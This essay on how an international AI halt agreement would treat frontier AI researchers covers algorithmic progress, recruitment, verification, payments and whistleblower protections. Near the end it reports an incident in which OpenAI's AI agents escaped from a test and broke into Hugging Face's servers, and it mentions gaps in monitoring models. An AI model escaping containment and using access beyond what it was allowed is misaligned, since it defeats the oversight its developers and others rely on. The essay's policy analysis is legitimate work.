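Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations each, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also said that day that more efficient training had let models reach higher capability with the same computing power or less.

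This news alarmed some supporters of chip limits. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller ones might soon be dangerous too. A reply pointed out that the claim covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

The concern is still reasonable. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that methods improve about sixfold a year. If gains continued at that rate and held at the smaller scale, a permitted run could match one of 10²⁶ operations after about two years and seven months of further research, but not without that research.

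Still, progress in algorithms is not the work of researchers alone. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because people need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

*speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45*

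Under this equation, a laboratory that doubled its labour would progress 46 percent faster, and one that doubled its research chips would progress 37 percent faster. A secret project with a tenth of a leading laboratory's labour and a hundredth of its research chips would progress at about 3.5 percent of that laboratory's speed. The exponents are assumptions, and the equation probably overstates how easily people and chips can substitute for each other. Still, the equation suggests that a secret project would gain a lot from importing finished methods, because rediscovering them would be slow.

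### What a recruit's lead is worth

The value of imported methods depends on how far ahead the recruit's old employer was:

*reduction in computing power needed = (yearly improvement in methods)^(lead in years)*

If methods improve sixfold a year, a recruit who brings a full year of unpublished improvements cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of six. Six months of improvements cuts it by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. A three-month training run that would have needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,700 with a year of improvements or 4,100 with six months of them, and fewer chips are cheaper and much easier to hide.

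The result is sensitive to the rate of improvement. The draft agreement uses an estimate of threefold a year, while Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold.

| Recruit's lead | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |

These numbers are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The full saving requires a recruit who knows every improvement of the period and remembers it well enough to reproduce it, which few people could do. If a year's sixfold gain came from three equally valuable improvements and the recruit knew only one of them, the saving would be 1.8-fold. The full saving also requires a new employer that has already mastered everything public, has engineers who can put the methods into practice, and trains at a scale where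 they work. Part of the gain may come from training data, which a recruit cannot memorize.

The recruit in the example delivers last year's methods and then contributes nothing, which in one respect understates a good recruit's value. A researcher who can also find new improvements, or teach others how to look for them, would speed up the project for as long as they stayed. Qian's value to China was mostly of this kind.

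### How knowledge ages under a halt

The Soviet Union's cooling-off period of about two and a half years for German nuclear specialists worked because Soviet programmes had moved on in the meantime. AI knowledge currently goes out of date far faster. Methods are becoming six times more efficient each year, so a researcher who sat idle for that long would return with methods nearly 90 times less efficient than the newest ones.

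An effective halt would remove most of this protection, because the more it slowed progress, the longer former researchers would stay worth recruiting. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a range he calls speculative. If research fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the idle researcher would be only about 1.6-fold behind after the same two and a half years, and the people ahead would mostly be those breaking the ban.

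Progress might slow by less than this. If labour fell to a tenth but the remaining researchers had as many chips as before, Greenblatt's equation would put progress at 28 percent of its old speed. Methods would still improve about 1.65-fold a year. A ban that tracked chips would presumably reduce both labour and chips, and secrecy would slow the remaining researchers further by keeping them from learning from each other.

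A halt would also preserve the gap between what insiders and the public know. Today a company's secret loses value within months, as others publish or discover the same idea. If everyone stopped publishing frontier work, a method that only one laboratory knew when the ban began could stay secret for years. Former employees would forget details, particularly settings they used to look up in the company's files. But they would probably remember which approach had worked, and knowing that often saves a newcomer the most effort.

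Garden leave would therefore have to last roughly as long as the halt, unless research under the agreement continued fast enough to make the old knowledge obsolete. But that research would also create new knowledge to protect.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold if other companies' models are included.

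Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers themselves must have sped up much more than twofold. Capability grows through both better methods and bigger training runs, so if better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips has not changed, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelvefold, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

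Others think AI contributed less to the speed-up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was just the late arrival of the reinforcement learning that had already sped up OpenAI. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would have reason to give them more chips, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share of the speed-up to under half. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of what it bought. These critics dispute how much AI contributed over the past year, but even a share of just under half would be large.

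A researcher who leaves Anthropic loses access to its internal models, and would lose much of a tenfold gain if the new employer had nothing comparable. But an employer with a good downloadable model could recover some of that gain, and would then need a much smaller team. AI may also be making it easier to get a method working after only reading about it. Anthropic reports that on one test of reproducing research results, AI systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

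A secret project may eventually need no experts. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until models become good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". Tom's Hardware describes a similar scenario from Anthropic, in which the supply of computing power determines the pace of the work and human engineers mostly oversee and check it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day, and models in one set of research tests produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Even at the low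 end, a project with a four-hundredth of OpenAI's capacity could match the labour of all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, though it would need more chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's equation, a project with a hundredth of a leading laboratory's research chips would need about 43 times the laboratory's labour to keep up, which is impossible with human recruits but might be possible with copies of a model.

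The expertise would then lie in the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them in full, unlike a physicist's expertise, and Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state. The most valuable recruit might be a systems administrator with access to the file rather than a brilliant theorist. Grants or garden leave for researchers would do nothing about a copy that someone had already stolen.

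Policies aimed at people would therefore matter most if an agreement took effect before AI could do the research unaided and kept it from reaching that point. Human experts would still be necessary during the halt, but each would be more productive than before. If AI had multiplied research labour tenfold and a ban then cut that labour to a tenth, the remainder would equal the whole field working without AI. A few researchers who broke the ban could do a lot of damage if they had good models and enough chips.

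There may be little time to set up such policies. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong by years. But the ISTC opened about two years after governments took up the idea, and an equally slow programme for AI researchers could start when most of the expertise it was meant to contain was already in model weights.

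## Proposals for researchers under an AI agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits chips and training runs, and it also sets rules for people. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody yet knows how to build AI much smarter than humans without risking human extinction. They want the halt to last until someone knows how, possibly for decades, so few of the researchers it idled could wait for it to end.

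### What the draft would require

The draft agreement restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Such research includes better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. The agreement's technical body would classify this work as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. The technical body could also move these boundaries, so a researcher's legal job might later become illegal.

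Member governments would also have to avoid assisting prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues had in mind cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their text binds governments, each of which must stop violations within its jurisdiction. In a follow-up post, MIRI describes the duty more broadly, as applying to people and companies wherever they go. Countries would probably have to pass their own laws to achieve that, as the United States did when it required its citizens to get a licence before helping China to make advanced chips.

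Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the rules and punished violations. Researchers who came across a restricted discovery could report it securely. The draft leaves the penalties to national law, but a footnote suggests that members might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

Members might not trust each other's agencies, so the draft lists three optional checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps observed by the researcher's own government. The technical body could monitor where these people worked, and American and Chinese auditors could be based in risky organisations, such as former AI companies. A version of the text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt,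 would also track researchers' whereabouts, which is much more intrusive than monitoring their employment.

The draft gives whistleblowers stronger guarantees. Governments could not punish anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and non-disclosure agreements could not prevent such reports. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and help them travel safely. Cash rewards appear only in the commentary, where Scher and colleagues warn that the rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Asylum would probably matter more than money to an engineer in a secret state project, but the engineer would have to get out of the country first.

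### Funded placements

The draft gives researchers little help in finding other work. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could seize privately owned chips if it compensated the owners, but about people who lose their jobs, they say only that incentives could complement penalties.

In one sentence of its follow-up post, MIRI proposes that member countries fund placements in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. MIRI does not say who would qualify, what they would earn, how long a placement would last or who would decide which research was safe enough. The science centres for Soviet weapons scientists had to answer similar questions and never worked out which experts mattered most.

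The same post also calls for deterrents. Researchers should know that they risk arrest if they do prohibited work, even if they move to a country outside the agreement. Governments should discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does with staff at some important research offices.

### How well the precedents fit

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work. It is a poor precedent for that, because the centre funded scientists who volunteered for particular projects and did not systematically track them outside those projects, let alone track a whole profession. The centre is a better precedent for the idea that incentives can help.

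They also cite Operation Paperclip as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. But the United States wanted the rockets its German recruits knew how to build, so the recruits could keep doing the work they loved, whereas an AI agreement would pay researchers to give that work up.

Biology has closer parallels. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain gene-splicing experiments, and a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety rules. In January 2012 flu researchers stopped experiments that might show how bird flu could spread between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but did so for about a year. The scientists could presumably stay in their laboratories and do other experiments. However, these pauses were short and voluntary, much less money was at stake, and Soviet scientists went on with gene-splicing during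 the first one.

Resident auditors have a firmer precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes in his 2026 paper on verification. But reactor inspectors mostly check equipment and procedures against written rules, while an auditor at an AI company would have to recognise a forbidden idea, possibly a new one. Former frontier researchers would be among the few people qualified to do this, so auditing could employ some of them, though it would also expose them to other companies' secrets.

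### Verification aimed at people

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, about a dozen aimed at people. He considers three kinds of violator: secret government projects, known companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups acting on their own.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. On a $100 million penalty, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million, enough to make up for most researchers' unvested shares. But a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the agreement's other members would have to fund the reward.

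Interviewers would ask researchers whether they had done restricted work since the ban began. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they inspect, but a right to question anyone who once worked in a field would be much broader. Scher would use lie detectors as an extra check and fund research to improve them. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

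Screening works badly when there are few violators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 5,000 researchers have broken the ban, and that a test catches 80 percent of violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent people. It would flag 40 violators and 495 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look, but being investigated would give some of the 495 a reason to leave the country.

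In a sting operation, police would pose as recruiters for a secret project and arrest researchers who agreed to join. Even a few publicised stings might make researchers suspicious of real offers, adding to the difficulty foreign recruiters already have in winning a stranger's trust. But stings could also make researchers wary of legitimate jobs abroad, including the safer ones that governments wanted them to take.

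Scher suggests other measures for known companies. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on employees' work devices, or companies could make staff work in secure rooms without their own phones. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no restricted research was under way, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. The statements would cost little money, but Scher concedes that they would not stop a highly competent violator. The secure rooms might do harm, since researchers with plenty of other offers could find them unbearable and quit.

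Scher ranks the methods in each group and puts polygraphs, stings and secure workplaces last. For known companies, he prefers automated review of their code, which could alert human inspectors only when it found a possible violation. He warns that governments could misuse many of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### How far research would fall

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He argues that most people and companies obey the law, that the research would carry a stigma and possibly a prison sentence, and that investors would withdraw their money. His estimate also depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

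The guess is plausible for people who decide for themselves whether to break the law, but it could be far too low for a country whose government orders the research. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a vast germ-weapons programme whose scientists did not risk prison for working there.

Even if Scher is right, 1 to 10 percent of the effort of 5,000 technical staff equals the full-time work of 50 to 500 people. If they worked separately and in secret, with a few chips each, they would probably achieve little. But 500 people in one place with a large data centre could be a serious project. Some leading models' technical reports have fewer authors than that, and DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199. An agreement would therefore need to stop violators from working together as well as reduce their number.

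### Five ways to hold researchers

Governments could combine several approaches, which would hold different people and go wrong in different ways.

| Option | Whom it would hold | Cost | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep staff at their companies on permitted work | People who like their colleagues or have shares still to vest | Mostly salaries the companies already pay | The team stays together, ready to restart |
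| Fund safety or applied research elsewhere | People who care most about doing research | Salaries and computing power | The work may keep restricted skills fresh |
| Pay people to stop | People who want a rest or a new career | Salaries alone | Experts have free time, and others may join the field to qualify |
| Restrict travel | People the authorities can name, willing or not | Little money | Resentment, early departures and advice by video call |
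| Punish | People with homes and families in member countries | Police, courts and inspectors | Violators leave for good, and those involved stay silent |

Keeping researchers at their companies would be the quickest option to arrange. Anthropic has already moved more than a hundred specialists to safety and security work without creating a new institution. The arrangement would last only while the companies had enough income, but they might be able to sell existing products for years because a ban would also stop rivals from releasing better models.

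Keeping teams together would be most dangerous if a country left the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. But the country would keep its researchers, and an intact team could begin work as soon as it got new chips.

Placing researchers elsewhere could break up those teams. Other members of the agreement would have less to fear from 20 specialists in 20 universities than from the same 20 in one office. But the specialists would lose the colleagues who gave them a reason to stay, and a university might not notice if one of them began working for someone else. Governments might therefore do best to disperse the small groups that know how to carry out the largest training runs, and leave most other staff where they are.

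Paying researchers to stop would suit those who already wanted to leave the field. It would be a bad fit for a 28-year-old who loved the work, because it would provide an income but nothing to do. Compliance would also be hard to monitor, since nobody would expect the researcher to turn up anywhere.

Of the options, only travel limits and punishment could stop someone who wanted to leave. But they might also push people out before they took effect, much as Michigan's non-compete law drove away some of the state's best inventors. Harsh penalties could also discourage reporting, because the people who know most about a secret project usually work on it. The draft forbids prosecuting whistleblowers in retaliation, but does not say clearly whether they could still be prosecuted for their own part in the violation. Immunity for people who came forward early would give them a safe way to leave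 the project.

### A worked example: paying 5,000 people

Suppose governments paid $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies:

*5,000 people × $1 million = $5 billion a year*

Each year of payments would cost nearly six times what the ISTC granted in its first 17 years combined, but that is still small compared with spending on AI. At 2025 prices, $5 billion would have bought about 160,000 high-end chips, enough for one or two of the largest data centres at the time. The payments would have come to a percent or two of what the biggest American technology companies were together spending each year, which was hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on data centres.

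The comparison makes the scheme look more affordable than it is. Companies spend this money because they expect to profit, and governments would not receive the savings if an agreement stopped the spending. Legislators would have to vote for large payments to people who were already rich, perhaps for decades. Twenty years at this rate would cost $100 billion.

The cost depends mostly on who qualifies. Paying 300 critical people $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, while paying 30,000 people $1 million each would cost $30 billion. If 3,000 of the 5,000 stayed at their companies on permitted work, governments would need only $2 billion to pay the other 2,000.

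A foreign recruiter could spend much less, offering 50 people $10 million a year each for a total of $500 million. Because nobody would know in advance which 50 it wanted, matching the offer for all 5,000 would cost $50 billion a year. Member governments could not outbid the recruiter, so they would have to rely on payments together with other things that keep people at home, such as family, interesting work and the risk of arrest.

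### Objections and replies

One objection is that the rules would treat thousands of people who have done nothing wrong as suspects. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A file of leading researchers and their current jobs would be just what a recruiter needed, and an interview would give a foreign intelligence officer a chance to make an offer. An official from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to guard against this, but might also stop a researcher in an authoritarian state from speaking freely.

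A ban on teaching and publishing would face legal trouble in the United States as well. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government has restricted nuclear weapons information since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. A ban on teaching and publishing a few specific methods would have a better chance in court than a broad ban covering any method of improving AI.

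Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They write that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow powers, shared control and transparency. Their argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade people who think it is far off. In either case, the argument justifies only the measures that the agreement needs, and tracking every researcher's movements is hard to defend as one of them.

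Others may object to rewarding people for dangerous work. Chip designers might object strongly, because the draft would also stop them from improving AI chips, and nobody has proposed placements for them. But the payments are for future restraint, whatever the recipients did before. To discourage people from entering the field for the money, governments could accept only those who had worked in it before negotiations began. They could also pay for useful work instead of idleness, which voters would probably find easier to accept.

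Permitted research could also keep restricted skills fresh. Someone who trains a model to find new drugs uses many of the methods needed for a general-purpose model. Two partial remedies in Scher's catalogue are to make researchers register their plans in advance and to review their results before publication. But the agreement cannot avoid this problem altogether. One of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is a strong record of AI safety research, and former frontier researchers are among the people best able to do that work. To meet that condition, members would have to accept some practice in restricted skills.

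The rules might also drive foreign nationals home. An engineer on an American work visa who loses a job generally has to find another sponsor quickly or leave. Many of the top AI researchers in America come from abroad, so the number affected could be large. If China had joined the agreement, researchers who returned there would still be subject to the rules, but they would strengthen the team that China could use if the agreement collapsed. Researchers who returned to a country outside the agreement would escape the rules completely.

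Researchers' need for a job to stay in a country seems the easiest problem to fix, because governments could simply drop the requirement. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who were experts in weapons and other high technology. A similar offer could let AI researchers and their families settle permanently. It would also reduce the harm from monitoring, since people who feel secure in a country are less likely to take an interview as a hint that they should leave.

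### Whether employees would trust a reporting channel

The agreement would depend heavily on employees reporting violations, and recent disputes at OpenAI suggest that many would hesitate. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

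The researchers disagree. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

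OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

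Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. But a colleague who knows only what the two sides have said could reasonably conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is risky, even one the company invited. That belief would discourage reporting whether or not the dismissals were fair.

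Reporting inside the company may not work either. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter says two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly defended the pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule.

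The law offers employees limited help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. California has since passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

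An agreement would fix part of this by making the research itself illegal, so anyone who reported it would be reporting a crime. It would not settle disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the company says it punished employees for how they handled secrets. A company could say the same about someone who reported a banned experiment, since it would be hard to describe the experiment without revealing how it worked. The draft's technical body would run its own confidential channels, which could help if employees were free to send it trade secrets and the body decided what inspectors needed to know. But the draft requires the body to pass on everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. An American engineer might hesitate to report an employer if the details would also go to China, and a Chinese engineer would have to trust that the report would not reveal who had sent it.
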